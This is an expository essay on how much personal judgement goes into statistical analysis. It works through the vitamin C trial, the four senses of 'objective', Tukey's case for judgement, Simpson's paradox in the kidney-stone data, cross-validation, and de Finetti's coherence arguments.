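# Subjectivity and provisional conclusions in statistics: can data speak for themselves?

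## What goes into a statistical analysis, and what "objective" can mean

Statistics is the practice of collecting numerical observations and drawing conclusions from them. The conclusions usually reach beyond the observations, from a few hundred voters to an electorate or from a few dozen patients to everyone with the same illness. Because these conclusions can be wrong, statisticians use probability to describe how reliable they are. Two broad schools disagree about how to do this. Frequentists judge a method by how often it would lead to error if researchers repeated the same study many times. Bayesians, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, use probability to express uncertainty about a hypothesis and revise that probability when they get data.

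In any statistical analysis, somebody decides what to measure, which observations to keep and what method to apply. Yet people trust statistical results partly because they seem not to depend on who worked them out, and say that the data speak for themselves. Statisticians have long argued about how much personal judgement the decisions behind an analysis involve, whether one school relies on it more than the other, and how firmly anyone should hold the conclusions.

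### A trial of vitamin C

A very small data set is enough to show most of what goes into a statistical analysis. In *Statistical Analysis and the Illusion of Objectivity*, Berger and Berry (1988) imagined an experiment on vitamin C and the common cold. The investigator recruits 17 pairs of people, each pair matched as closely as possible, and tosses a coin for each pair to decide who takes vitamin C and who takes a placebo. Neither the subjects nor the staff know who has taken which. After 24 hours, the investigator notes which member of each pair has had more relief. Vitamin C does better in 13 pairs and the placebo in the other 4.

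To get from those counts to a conclusion an analyst needs a *statistical model*, which is a family of probability distributions assumed to have produced the data. The obvious family here treats each pair as the toss of a coin that may be lopsided. Let p be the probability that vitamin C does better in a pair. This p is a *parameter*, an unknown number that picks out one member of the family. If the pairs do not influence one another and p is the same for all of them, the probability of exactly 13 wins for vitamin C is

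2380 × p¹³ × (1 − p)⁴

where 2380 is the number of ways of choosing which 13 of the 17 pairs those are. Now hold the result at 13 and let p vary. Read in this way, the formula is the *likelihood*: the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown parameter. At p = ½ it is 0.018. It peaks at p = 13/17, or about 0.76, where it is 0.22, roughly twelve times as high. That does not make 0.76 twelve times as probable as ½. The likelihood compares how well different values of p fit the data, and it leaves out how believable each value was to begin with.

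The *null hypothesis*, H for short, is the claim that vitamin C has no effect, so that p = ½ and every pair is a fair toss. The usual frequentist measure of the evidence against H is the *p-value*: the probability, if H were true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. (The p in its name has nothing to do with the parameter p.) Thirteen wins or more for vitamin C count as at least that extreme, and so do thirteen or more for the placebo. Seventeen fair tosses can fall in 131,072 equally probable sequences, so the calculation is a matter of counting:

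p-value = 2 × (2380 + 680 + 136 + 17 + 1) / 131,072 = 0.049

The numbers in the bracket count the sequences with 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 wins for vitamin C, and the doubling adds the corresponding results for the placebo. Most users of statistics call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one, at 0.049, just qualifies. The calculation assumes that vitamin C does nothing, so the p-value is not the probability that this assumption is true.

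Anyone who wants a probability for H itself has to supply a *prior*, the probability of H before the data are taken into account. *Bayes's theorem* turns it into a *posterior*, the probability of H afterwards:

P(H | data) = P(data | H) × P(H) / P(data)

The upright bar means "given", and P(data) is the probability of the data averaged over H and its rival, each weighted by its prior. The rival hypothesis, that vitamin C has some effect, covers many values of p, so the Bayesian must also spread its prior probability over those values. Berger and Berry spread it evenly over a range centred on ½ and let the reader set the top of the range at the largest p they would reasonably expect.

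Readers can analyze the same 17 pairs, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still reach different posterior probabilities for H. For a reader who sets the top of the range at 0.9, thirteen wins have a probability of 0.018 under H and an average probability of 0.067 under the rival hypothesis, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1 against H. If this reader began with a probability of ½ for H, the posterior is 0.21. Another reader, who thinks vitamin C could at best be marginally useful and sets the top at 0.6, also begins at ½ but ends at 0.41. The starting probability matters too. With the top at 0.9, a reader who began at 0.9 for H ends at about 0.71, and one who began at 0.1 ends at about 0.03.

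### Choices that come before the arithmetic

The prior is the most visible thing an analyst adds to the data. But the analyst makes many other choices before that, and the p-value depends on them as much as the posterior does.

The investigator had to decide what "better" means, and chose to compare relief from symptoms at 24 hours. Another investigator might have chosen 48 hours, or the number of days until the subject returned to work. For simplicity, Berger and Berry also use only the direction of the difference in each pair, not its size. They note that a more detailed analysis would use the actual levels of relief. Gelman and Hennig (2017), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, describe the same decision in modelling elections, where an analyst can predict the winner or the margin. Predicting only the winner is easier to explain but generally throws information away.

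Researchers also have to decide how to match participants. Identical twins would be ideal, but few trials can recruit 17 pairs of twins with colds, so researchers must judge whether age matters more than general health or how long the cold has lasted.

Exclusions can matter a great deal in such a small trial. Suppose the investigator drops a pair because one subject had also been taking a decongestant. If vitamin C did better in that pair, 12 wins in 16 remain and the p-value rises to 0.077. If the investigator had instead measured later and one vitamin C win had become a loss, 12 wins in 17 would give a p-value of 0.14. Either small change moves the p-value above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

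The model itself makes assumptions that 17 results can hardly test, such as that the pairs are independent. If several pairs came from one household and shared a virus, they would provide less information than the same number of separate tosses. Counting extreme results in both directions is also a convention. An analyst interested only in benefit would count one direction and report 0.025.

Gelman and Hennig list seven kinds of outside information that analysts bring to data, including which variables to adjust for, whether to treat an odd observation as an error, and what shape of curve to fit. Only one of the seven, numerical information about particular parameters, is usually called "prior information". Analysts often use the other six without labeling them. One-click analysis software still relies on outside information, since the user has decided how to code the data and what to leave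 out.

None of this makes the choices arbitrary. A physician could probably give good reasons for measuring relief at 24 hours, and better ones for excluding a patient who took a second medicine. But those reasons would come from knowledge of colds and drugs, not from the numbers 13 and 4.

### Four senses of "objective"

Whether all this makes the analysis "subjective" depends on what the word means, and the question is hard to discuss calmly. Berger and Berry remark that "the next worst thing to being a fraud is to be 'nonobjective'". Gelman and Hennig object that people use "objective" both to describe a method and to praise it. A method with no settings to adjust is objective in the sense that the analyst decides nothing, which can be a defect when the built-in settings don't suit the problem. Reiss and Sprenger's philosophical survey, *Scientific Objectivity* (2014), separates the objectivity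 of science's products, such as theories and results, from the objectivity of its processes. Arguments about statistics benefit from a finer division into four senses.

In one sense, something is objective if it exists independently of what anyone believes or feels about it. Reiss and Sprenger describe two people who disagree over whether a coloured patch is green or brown. A spectroscope reading of 510 nanometres shows that it is green, whatever either of them believes. In the corresponding sense, something is subjective if it exists only in someone's mind or from someone's standpoint. How miserable a cold feels is one example. A degree of belief is also subjective in this sense, even if it is sensible.

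In everyday speech, "objective" more often means *free of personal bias*. A result is objective in this sense if the researcher's hopes, loyalties and financial interests have not influenced it, and "subjective" then means slanted. Researchers aim for this kind of objectivity when they keep subjects and staff from knowing who took vitamin C. Reiss and Sprenger treat freedom from values as a separate conception, with some justification, because a value judgement need not involve anyone's private wishes. For example, a health agency might demand stronger evidence for an expensive drug than for a cheap vitamin.

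A third use of "objective" refers to *agreement between people*. A finding is objective if others with the necessary training can examine it and reach the same view, and subjective if it remains one person's opinion. Gelman and Hennig emphasize agreement because, on their account, people can access a reality independent of observers only through personal observations, which they then share and compare.

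Lastly, a result may be objective because *a fixed rule produced it*. Anyone who follows the steps gets the same number, and no step requires judgement. "Subjective" here means that somebody had to use judgement, which need not have been poor.

The vitamin C trial shows how easily something can be objective in one sense but not another. The trial measures relief from a cold, which is a feeling and so depends on a mind, but blinding protects the record of that relief from personal bias. A posterior probability of 0.21 is a degree of belief, so it also depends on a mind, but a fixed rule produced it from a stated prior, and anyone who accepts the prior and the model must accept the result.

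A rule can also leave no room for discretion and, if everyone accepts it, secure agreement without having any connection with the truth. Reiss and Sprenger give the example of settling every disagreement by ruling that whoever speaks first is right. The 0.05 threshold is more respectable but somewhat similar, since it is mechanical and widely shared, and no fact about colds makes 0.05 the right figure rather than 0.04. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth either, because a whole profession can share a prejudice.

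Defenders of frequentist probability call it objective because it concerns how often things happen in the world, regardless of what anyone believes. Gelman and Hennig reply that someone must still define the reference set, the collection of repetitions over which the frequency is calculated. For example, if one treatment wins 13 of a trial's 17 pairs and the other wins 4, the p-value is 0.049 if every imagined repetition has 17 pairs, but 0.021 if every repetition continues until each treatment has won at least four times.

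These distinctions matter because an argument against objectivity in one sense is often mistaken for an argument against it in every sense. Berger and Berry grant that an experiment can yield objective data, but they deny that the data can yield a conclusion without input from the person who interprets them. Their claim is about discretion and agreement, and a reader can accept it without suspecting any investigator of bias.

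### Three readings of "the data speak for themselves"

The slogan that data "speak for themselves" is as ambiguous as the word "objective". In the strictest sense, it means that the data alone determine the conclusion. In a weaker sense, it means that the data and a public method together determine it, so that anyone who applies the method gets the same answer. It can also mean that enough data will bring everyone to the same conclusion, whatever views they started with.

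The strict reading is in trouble even with 17 pairs. Thirteen and four yield no measure of evidence at all until somebody supplies a model, and depending on what else that person supplies they yield 0.049, 0.025, 0.21 or 0.41. (The first pair of figures and the second measure different things, which is part of the difficulty.)

The claim that data "speak for themselves" is much more plausible when the method is public. Everyone who accepts the coin-tossing model, the counting of both directions and a fixed total of 17 gets the same p-value, 0.049, and a hostile reader can check it in a few minutes. That is a good part of what people want from objectivity. But people can still disagree about the method, so it needs its own defence.

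Berger and Berry accept that with large amounts of data either school can often give a reasonably objective summary of the evidence, except when testing a precise hypothesis, such as the claim that vitamin C has exactly no effect. Seventeen pairs are in any case far too few to bring readers into agreement, since those who began with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for H are still at 0.03 and 0.71.

The idea behind the slogan has long attracted serious people, and for good reasons. An early example is the Statistical Society of London, which became the Royal Statistical Society in 1887. The Spectator reported in March 1834 that, at the founding meeting, the mathematician Charles Babbage moved that the new body collect and classify facts about the condition and prospects of society. Its prospectus went further and ruled out opinions. *On the Relation of Statistics to Political Economy*, the physician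 William Guy's 1865 address to the Society, quotes the "first and most essential rule" of its conduct as "to exclude carefully all opinions from its transactions and publications". The Society's motto, *aliis exterendum* ("for others to thresh out"), meant that Fellows were to gather the facts and leave the interpretation to others.

Guy thought the rule was mistaken, but he understood that the founders wanted to distance themselves from the unfounded assertions that, in his view, had made up much of the work of political economists and social reformers. The 1838 introduction to the Society's first journal, reprinted in MacTutor's *Journal of the Statistical Society of London*, gives a better argument for the rule. A statistician who offers only deductions asks readers to trust them, whereas one who prints the figures "supplies the material which each individual may himself examine and compare".

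The Society also tried to take discretion away from the people who gathered the facts. *The Scientific Rationality of Early Statistics, 1833–1877* (Okazawa, 2018) compares its practice with that of John Sinclair, who in 1790 sent a questionnaire of more than 160 questions to the clergy of all 938 Scottish parishes. The replies filled 21 volumes and varied with each minister's knowledge, enthusiasm and skill. The Society preferred blank forms and a strict division of labour, which left observers little leeway. It used fixed rules to pursue objectivity in the sense of freedom from bias, and these rules made it possible to add up returns from untrained observers. The method still depended on judgement, because whoever designed the form decided which facts to collect, and different designs gave different facts. As late as 1872 the Society's president, William Farr, admitted that England, Scotland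 and Ireland took their censuses in different ways, which raised doubts about whether the results were comparable.

The ban on opinions did not last long. In May 1835 the Society's treasurer, Henry Hallam, described how the magistrates of Ypres had provided for the poor in 1530. His account contained no figures and gave his opinion that the Belgian rules were the model for later English law. In December another member, G. R. Porter, read a paper on the connection between crime and ignorance. Guy was glad of such disobedience. He told his audience that many of the Society's most valued papers came from men who put up with the labour of collecting facts "because they had opinions which they wished to bring to the test". On this view, people look for one set of facts rather than another because of their opinions, and a society that really excluded opinions would have had little reason to fill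 in its tables.

By 1838 the Society had moved towards a weaker reading of the slogan. According to the introduction to its journal, statisticians do not reject all deductions; their conclusions need only rest on well-attested data and "admit of mathematical demonstration". This is the public-method reading, stated as an ambition. Okazawa also finds something close to the long-run reading among the Fellows, who learned to distrust their own observations and wait until the facts had accumulated.

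It would be unfair, however, to count the rule's collapse against statistical inference. Aldrich (2010), in *Mathematics in the London/Royal Statistical Society 1834-1934*, shows that probability had no part in the Society's original project and that mathematical papers began to appear regularly in its journal only in 1883. The founders had tables but no p-values or posteriors. Their experience is evidence against the idea that facts can be gathered without a point of view, but it leaves open whether a formal method, applied to facts already gathered, could do what the tables could not.

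## Why no data set says how it should be analysed

By the 1950s statisticians had a theory of inference, which the Statistical Society's founders had lacked, and many hoped it would settle which analysis was right. John Tukey (1962) thought this hope was misplaced. In *The Future of Data Analysis*, he argued that good analysis depends heavily on judgement and that statisticians should admit it. Huber (2011) writes in *Prolegomena to the Theory and Practice of Data Analysis* that most mathematical statisticians ignored the paper at first, and that the others may have listened only because of Tukey's stature and background in pure mathematics.

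### Tukey's case for judgement

Tukey argued against the view that "statistics is optimization". On this view, a statistician states some assumptions, picks a criterion such as the smallest average error, and proves that one procedure is best, which seems to leave nothing to opinion. Tukey traced the view to a wish that data analysis "should not appear to be a matter of judgment". He wrote that many who felt this way would have liked to drop the words "appear to". When pressed, though, they would agree that the best procedure depends on the assumptions and the criterion, and perhaps even that choosing them takes judgement.

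Even the best way to find the centre of a single set of numbers depends on the distribution they come from. If the distribution is symmetrical and all values within a range are about equally probable, the midpoint between the smallest and largest numbers works well. If it is close to the bell-shaped normal distribution, the ordinary mean is good. If extreme values are slightly more common than in a normal distribution, it helps to drop a few numbers from each end before averaging, and if they are much more common, the median is better. Mathematics and simulation can show which method suits which distribution, but somebody still has to decide which distribution to expect.

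Tukey was content for statisticians to keep proving theorems about optimal methods, but he wanted them to treat the results like a similar one in elementary calculus. Students work out which shape of container has the least surface for its volume, and people accept that milk bottles have a different shape.

He named three sources of judgement that almost every analysis draws on: experience of the subject the data come from, experience of how particular techniques have worked across many fields, and abstract results about the techniques, from proofs or simulation. He included theory, but wrote that it has "to guide, not command".

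Tukey's plainest illustration is the odd observation. Surveyors distinguish errors, which they have to accept, from blunders, whose effects they must avoid. Tukey called the observations that blunders produce "wild shots", and a few of them can do a lot of damage. Suppose that a tenth of the measurements are wild and scatter three times as widely as the rest. Variance, the usual measure of scatter, grows with the square of the width, so the wild tenth contributes as much to the variance (0.1 × 9 = 0.9) as the other nine-tenths combined (0.9 × 1 = 0.9).

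An analyst would therefore like to know which observations are wild, but Tukey pointed out that nobody can be sure from a single body of data alone. A statistician can usually argue that a suspicious value is just a large ordinary error. He gave a formula that mixes two bell curves:

probability density = (1 − θ) × narrow bell curve + θ × wide bell curve

The same probability model might describe a single distribution in which extreme values are fairly common, a process that an outside disturbance upsets with probability θ, or a measurement whose precision varies irregularly. If the observations are independent, any given data set has the same probability under all three accounts, so no number of observations could favour one over another.

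This often does not matter because, as Tukey noted, the treatments that work for one case seem to work for the others. It does matter when the odd value may be what the researcher is looking for. One high reading in a series of water tests might come from a dirty flask, in which case the chemist should discard it, or from a brief discharge of contaminated water, in which case the chemist should report it urgently. The chemist can't tell which happened from the readings alone, but might find out by checking the flask.

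### Yates and the appalling position

If analysis needs judgement, competent analysts may reach different results, and this alarmed some statisticians. In a 1955 discussion printed in the Royal Statistical Society's journal, Frank Yates observed that it is easy to devise two tests that behave properly when a hypothesis is true and are, on average, about equally good at detecting that it is false. Yet the two may give very different results on a given data set. Yates feared an "appalling position" in which "one can get any answer one wants" by consulting enough statisticians.

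Tukey came across the remark while reading old discussions, and replied in his 1962 paper that it had "surprised, and a little shocked" him. He wrote that the remark, if taken more seriously than Yates had probably meant it, came close to picturing statistics as an authoritarian structure for producing "official" results. In the days of sail, British admirals all had to manoeuvre on the same principles because they could not communicate with one another. Statisticians can communicate, so they have more to gain from special knowledge and flexible methods than to lose by behaving differently.

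This reply defends honest analysts who explain their reasons to each other well, but it does less to stop Yates's customer, who visits one statistician after another until one gives the desired answer, and then reports only that answer. Making everyone use the same test would not remove the problem either, because the other test would still give a different result if someone ran it.

In his later lectures, *Exploratory Data Analysis*, Tukey (1993) conceded that one standard model with one "optimal" answer helps to avoid conflict about what data mean. He called this advantage "essentially administrative" and thought that it led, at least occasionally, to an inadequate analysis. Researchers have since studied how often analysts disagree by giving many of them the same data.

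### The argument in three premises

The case that Tukey and others have made comes down to three premises:

1. More than one analysis fits the data acceptably.
2. These analyses give different answers to the researcher's question.
3. Choosing between them takes information or aims that the data do not contain.

If all three are true, the data do not determine the answer. Philosophers call this kind of situation *underdetermination*.

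The first premise is trivially true, because a mathematician can always construct peculiar models that fit any data set. It becomes interesting if several *reasonable* analyses fit. Peter McCullagh and John Nelder thought this was common, and wrote in a 1989 textbook that data "will often point with almost equal emphasis at several possible models". Tong includes this passage in a collection of remarks on statistics, along with a more pessimistic one by the statistician David Freedman. Freedman held that nobody can infer the "right" model from data without strong prior theory to limit the possibilities, and that the social sciences rarely have such theory.

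The second premise can fail, so it needs checking in each case. Two models may fit equally well and lead to practically the same conclusion, and then the choice between them is harmless. For this reason Huber recommends "what-if" analyses, in which the analyst leaves out part of the data, pools some groups or tries a simpler model, and sees whether the conclusion changes.

The third premise is the most contested, because some methods seem to let the data determine the analysis. Two worked cases will help before we discuss those methods.

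### Copper in drinking water

*On p-values* (Davies, 2016) analyses measurements of the copper in a sample of drinking water to estimate the amount and give a range of reasonable values around the estimate. The usual method assumes that the readings follow a normal distribution and treats its centre as the amount of copper. It then produces a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a procedure that would cover the true value in a stated share of repetitions if the model were right. The 90% interval runs from 1.978 to 2.054 milligrams per litre.

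Davies asks why anyone should use the normal distribution here rather than, say, the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. The two are hard to tell apart in a small set of readings, but they lead to different precision. With the same standard deviation and a large sample, the interval from a Laplace model is only about 0.71 times as wide as the one from a normal model, because the centre of a sharply peaked distribution can be estimated more precisely.

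This trick can be taken much further with a distribution made up of many thin spikes, like the teeth of a comb, whose outline follows the bell curve. It could pass many ordinary checks of fit. But a tiny shift of the comb moves readings off the teeth and into the gaps, where the model makes them nearly impossible, so the interval can shrink to almost nothing. No chemist would believe in that much precision. Davies concludes that, for methods based on the likelihood, the problem has no stable answer until the analyst restricts the models. He favours restricting them to "bland" ones, such as the normal. This is sensible, since it stops an analyst from creating precision merely by choosing a spiky distribution, but the restriction comes from the analyst rather than the readings.

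Davies also compares three methods of analysis. The first is the usual one. The second keeps every normal distribution whose typical samples would resemble the readings in mean, variance, most extreme value and general shape. The third drops the assumption of a normal distribution and uses a *robust* estimate, which extreme values have little effect on. To get p-values, he supposes that the legal limit is 2.1 and tests the hypothesis that the copper level is at or above it.

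| Method | 90% interval | p-value for "2.1 or more" |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, normal distribution | 1.978 to 2.054 | 0.0004 |
| Normal distributions that resemble the readings | 1.945 to 2.087 | 0.045 |
| Robust estimate | 1.964 to 2.067 | 0.01 |

The largest p-value is about a hundred times the smallest. This is Yates's appalling position on a small scale, but the practical damage is limited because all three intervals lie below 2.1, and an inspector who used the conventional 0.05 threshold would pass the water whichever method the laboratory chose. An inspector who required a p-value below 0.005 would pass it only if the laboratory used the first method.

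The two intervals differ partly because they answer different questions. The second contains the centres for which some normal distribution describes the readings adequately. Davies stresses that it does not measure how precisely anyone knows the amount of copper, so it is a mistake to read it as a wider confidence interval.

The analyst must also decide which feature of the model represents the amount of copper in the water. The mean and median are the same in a normal distribution, so their shared value is an obvious candidate, but they differ in a skewed distribution such as the log-normal, where an analyst could defend either. Hennig (2020), in *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis*, quotes Davies as believing that the water contains a true but unknown amount of copper, but not that there is a true but unknown parameter value.

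The robust method also requires a choice, because there are many robust estimates. Davies reports how the committee behind a German standard for analyzing water and sewage sludge chose one. In one member's experience, the median worked better than the mean, but not as well as the mean after removing outliers. The committee therefore chose an estimate that behaves like a smoothed version of the mean without outliers. It relied on the second of Tukey's sources of judgement, experience of how techniques have performed elsewhere. That is a good reason for the choice, and no single set of copper readings could have supplied it.

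### Two treatments for kidney stones

The copper analyses differ in how strong they make the evidence look. In a well-known comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, the analyses differ over which treatment is better. Treatment A was open surgery and treatment B a less invasive operation through a small puncture. The figures are the numbers of successes:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
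| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B for both small and large stones, but B did better overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal *Simpson's paradox*. This happened because large stones are harder to treat, and they made up 75% of A's cases but only 23% of B's.

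Whether to use the separate rows or the totals depends on how the patients came to be in those groups. The usual account is that doctors tended to choose open surgery for the larger stones. If so, the totals make A look worse because it was used on more of the difficult cases, and a fair comparison should assume the same mix of small and large stones for both treatments. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. With that mix, the overall success rate would be 83% for A and 78% for B, almost exactly the reverse of the totals.

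The same numbers could have come from a different study, in which researchers assigned the treatments by tossing a coin and the rows separate patients who stayed free of infection in the following week from patients who did not. In that study, 270 of B's patients avoided infection but only 87 of A's did. Preventing infection would be part of B's benefit, so comparing the treatments separately among infected and uninfected patients would remove B's main advantage from the comparison. The totals would be the right figures to use, and B would be the better treatment.

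Both accounts fit the counts perfectly and would still do so if the table had 700,000 patients, whereas enough readings would eventually settle the choice between a normal and a Laplace distribution. Choosing between the accounts takes outside knowledge, but as in the vitamin C trial, that does not make the choice a matter of taste. Stone size precedes treatment, and a doctor can say whether it influenced which treatment a patient received.

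Splitting by stone size may not be enough, either, because the comparison within each row would still be unfair if the more skilled surgeons mostly performed one of the operations. Researchers call a hidden influence like this, which affects both the treatment and the outcome, a *confounder*. In the published discussion of Gelman and Hennig's paper, the medical statistician Robert Grant gives an example from research on Down syndrome. The odds of the condition among babies of mothers who smoked were 0.80 times the odds among other babies, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 0.98. The mothers who smoked were younger, and this age difference explains the apparent protective effect of smoking.

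Grant slightly overstates the case in saying that statistics cannot detect confounding and that people recognize it through intuition and knowledge of the subject. Once researchers have recorded the mother's age, they can calculate whether adjusting for it changes the result. But the calculation can't show that they ought to adjust. In the second kidney-stone account, adjusting for infection also changes the result, yet it is a mistake.

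Sometimes nobody has recorded the facts that would settle the matter. If the hospital had lost the stone sizes, only the bottom row of the table would remain, and no technique could recover A's advantage from it. Tukey warned of this danger again in "Sunset Salvo", a 1986 article that offered statisticians some remedies for hubris. The first, as quoted in *Antihubrisines*, a post on John D. Cook's website, is that "the data may not contain the answer". Having some data and "an aching desire for an answer" does not guarantee a reasonable one. In another passage, quoted in TodayInSci's *TukeyJohn Quotations*, Tukey described the feeling that one need only receive the data to announce "what the real answer is", which he thought every statistician had to fight repeatedly.

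### Letting a procedure choose

A natural objection is that analysts no longer need to choose a model by judgement, because they can use *cross-validation*. They divide the data into parts, fit each candidate model to all but one part, test its predictions on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. They then choose the model with the best average score. The objection is serious because others can check the test, and an analyst's preferred model can score worse than another.

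But before anyone can run the test, somebody has to choose a *loss function*, the rule that scores a wrong prediction. Suppose the models must predict success or failure for each patient in the kidney-stone data, and the score counts wrong predictions. Treatment succeeds more than half the time in every group in the table, so any sensible model will predict success for everybody and be wrong about the 138 patients whose treatment failed. Treatment and stone size make no difference to this score. If the models give probabilities instead, and the score penalizes inaccurate ones, a model that includes stone size will beat one that leaves it out, because success rates for small and large stones differ so much.

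That seems to favour splitting the table, which is the right answer on the usual account. But cross-validation would favour the split just as strongly if the rows recorded infections. Infection also helps to predict failure, so a model that includes it predicts better, and in that model A looks like the better treatment. An analyst who took the treatment effect from the model that predicted best would be right on the usual account but wrong if the rows recorded infections. Cross-validation was good for predicting which patients would recover, but the doctor wanted to know which treatment to give. Huber thinks that blind, automated procedures are almost certain to run into Simpson's paradox without their users knowing.

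The analyst must also choose which methods to compare, and the best of them may tie. Davies describes 72 tissue samples from patients with one of two types of leukaemia, each with measurements on 3,571 genes. His automatic procedure adds one gene at a time and stops when the best remaining gene is no better than random noise. It keeps three genes, and a simple rule using them misclassifies one sample. Earlier researchers had tried 42 classification schemes on the same data. Two of these, one using 25 genes and the other all 3,571, also made one mistake each, so the number of mistakes gives no reason to prefer any of the three methods.

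A hospital that wants a cheap test would choose the rule with three genes, but that rule might not satisfy a biologist who wants to know which genes are connected with the disease. One gene that Davies's procedure rejects is very strongly associated with the type of leukaemia when considered alone (p-value about 0.000000008), but adds little to the prediction once the first three are in the model (p-value 0.25). Whether it is "relevant" depends on what the researcher wants to know.

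Cross-validation also requires the analyst to assume that future cases will resemble past ones. The analyst should divide the data according to which future cases matter. A model that predicts well for patients left out at random may do badly in a new hospital, so a fairer test of how it would do there would leave out whole hospitals. No division can test the model under conditions that the data never covered. The mathematician Erica Thompson, in a passage that Tong reprints in *Perspectives on Applied Statistics*, argues that a model's reliability outside the range of the available data depends entirely on the modeller's judgement.

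*Nonparametric* methods avoid assuming a distribution of a particular shape, such as the normal. Tukey praised them as an outstanding first step away from unjustified assumptions, but did not think analysts should stop there. Many of these methods still assume that the observations are independent. The *bootstrap*, for instance, estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples at random from the data and repeating the calculation on each. Huber says such methods work best when the data are homogeneous and have little structure, and fail with most time series, where the order of the observations matters. In an earlier essay in Tong's collection, he remarked that the bootstrap spread quickly because people falsely believed they could use it without judgement.

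Other automatic methods produce suggestions that users then adjust. One standard procedure estimates which power of the measurements an analyst should use, such as the square or the square root. In the discussion of Gelman and Hennig's paper, Nicholas Cox points out that an experienced researcher who gets an estimate of 0.1 will take logarithms, which correspond to a power of zero. The method's inventors stressed that users need not always take its results literally.

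Tukey did more than anyone to encourage statisticians to plot their data and look for surprises. This approach still requires more than the data, because a surprise is a departure from what somebody expected. Gelman (2025), in *exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing*, argues that Tukey's exploratory methods are based on models and can work even better when analysts understand them that way.

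With an automatic method, an analyst who fixes the candidates, the score and the division of the data in advance has far less freedom to favour a preferred result. The analyst still exercises judgement, but at an earlier stage, where critics can see exactly what to dispute. Tukey would probably have approved, since he thought it very helpful to replace judgement with knowledge, as long as people then used the knowledge with judgement.

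### What data can rule out

Data can rule out some analyses even if they cannot select a single one. Davies shows this by lowering the smallest copper reading, which was 1.7. As he lowers it, fewer normal distributions resemble the readings. At 1.267 only one is left by his calculation, and at zero there are none, so the altered readings rule out the whole normal family whatever the analyst prefers.

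An analyst who used only the usual test would get no such warning. When Davies lowers the smallest reading to 0.7, the p-value for "2.1 or more" rises from 0.0004 to 0.015, because the odd value raises the standard deviation from 0.116 to 0.274. The evidence that the water is within the limit appears to weaken, although the only change is that one reading shows less copper. Checking the model's fit exposes the problem. The robust interval stays the same even if the smallest reading falls to zero.

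Eliminating models also takes some judgement. Davies had to decide in which respects a model should resemble the readings, and how closely. With a large data set, tests can detect departures too small to matter, and Huber warns that they may reject good approximate models for reasons unrelated to the scientific question. A test can show that a model does not fit in some respect, but whether that matters depends on what the model is for.

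Some failures to fit the data are hard to excuse for any purpose. The kidney-stone table cannot settle on its own which treatment is better, but it is hard to reconcile with an analysis that assumes success is equally likely for small and large stones. Treatment A succeeded for 93% of small stones and 73% of large ones, and treatment B for 87% and 69%.

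## Probability as personal judgement: de Finetti, Savage and Lindley

If the data cannot determine the analysis, someone has to use judgement. Subjective Bayesians express that judgement in numbers that must follow the rules of probability. They treat a probability as one person's degree of belief, given what that person knows. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, set out the idea in 1926. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary, reached it independently at about the same time, and the American statistician L. J. Savage built a theory of statistics on it in 1954.

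In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2024) describes a demonstration of probability as personal judgement. He asks someone for the probability that a coin will land heads and hears "50–50". He then flips the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks again. Nothing random is left, but most people repeat "50–50" after some hesitation. They are right to, because they have learned nothing about how the coin landed, while Spiegelhalter's own probability is now 0 or 1. Two people can therefore have different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken. Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show that even the first answer depended on trusting him.

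De Finetti opened his textbook with the claim that "probability does not exist". He was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, complains that readers routinely take the claim as a denial of probability itself.

### The price of a belief

A degree of belief is traditionally measured by a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if it rains tomorrow. If a commuter would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for £4, the commuter's *betting rate* for rain is 0.4. Bookmakers quote odds instead. Odds of o to 1 against an event correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + o), so a betting rate of 0.4 is the same as odds of 1.5 to 1 against.

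Any single rate between 0 and 1 is allowed, but some combinations are foolish. Someone who pays £6 for a ticket on rain and £5 for a ticket on a dry day has spent £11 and will get back £10 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. Probabilities are *coherent* if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

Other mistakes are harder to see. Suppose the commuter's rate is 0.4 for rain, 0.5 for a late train if it rains, and 0.3 for rain and a late train together. None of these looks odd. A bookmaker now makes three deals at the commuter's own prices:

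- The commuter buys, for £3, a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and the train is late.
- The commuter sells, for £5, a ticket that pays £10 if the train is late. If it stays dry, this deal is off and the £5 goes back.
- The commuter sells, for £2, a ticket that pays £5 if it rains.

| Commuter's gain or loss | Rain, train late | Rain, train on time | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | +£7 | −£3 | −£3 |
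| Second ticket | −£5 | +£5 | £0 |
| Third ticket | −£3 | −£3 | +£2 |
| Total | −£1 | −£1 | −£1 |

The commuter loses £1 whatever happens. The loss disappears only if the rate for "rain and late" equals 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, as the multiplication rule of probability requires. De Finetti showed that a person is safe from every Dutch book exactly when the rates lie between 0 and 1 and obey the addition and multiplication rules. On this account, the laws of probability are conditions for consistent beliefs, whether or not those beliefs concern games of chance.

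But bets are an imperfect measure, because a prize's value can depend on the event. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, gives the example of a £10,000 prize for correctly predicting a nearby nuclear explosion, which would be of little use to a winner fleeing the radiation. De Finetti also gave an argument that doesn't use bets. People state a number for each event and receive a penalty equal to the square of the number's distance from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for a dry day has a total penalty of 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. The coherent numbers 0.55 and 0.45 give a lower penalty in either case, 0.405 or 0.605. Trainers have used such scores with weather forecasters.

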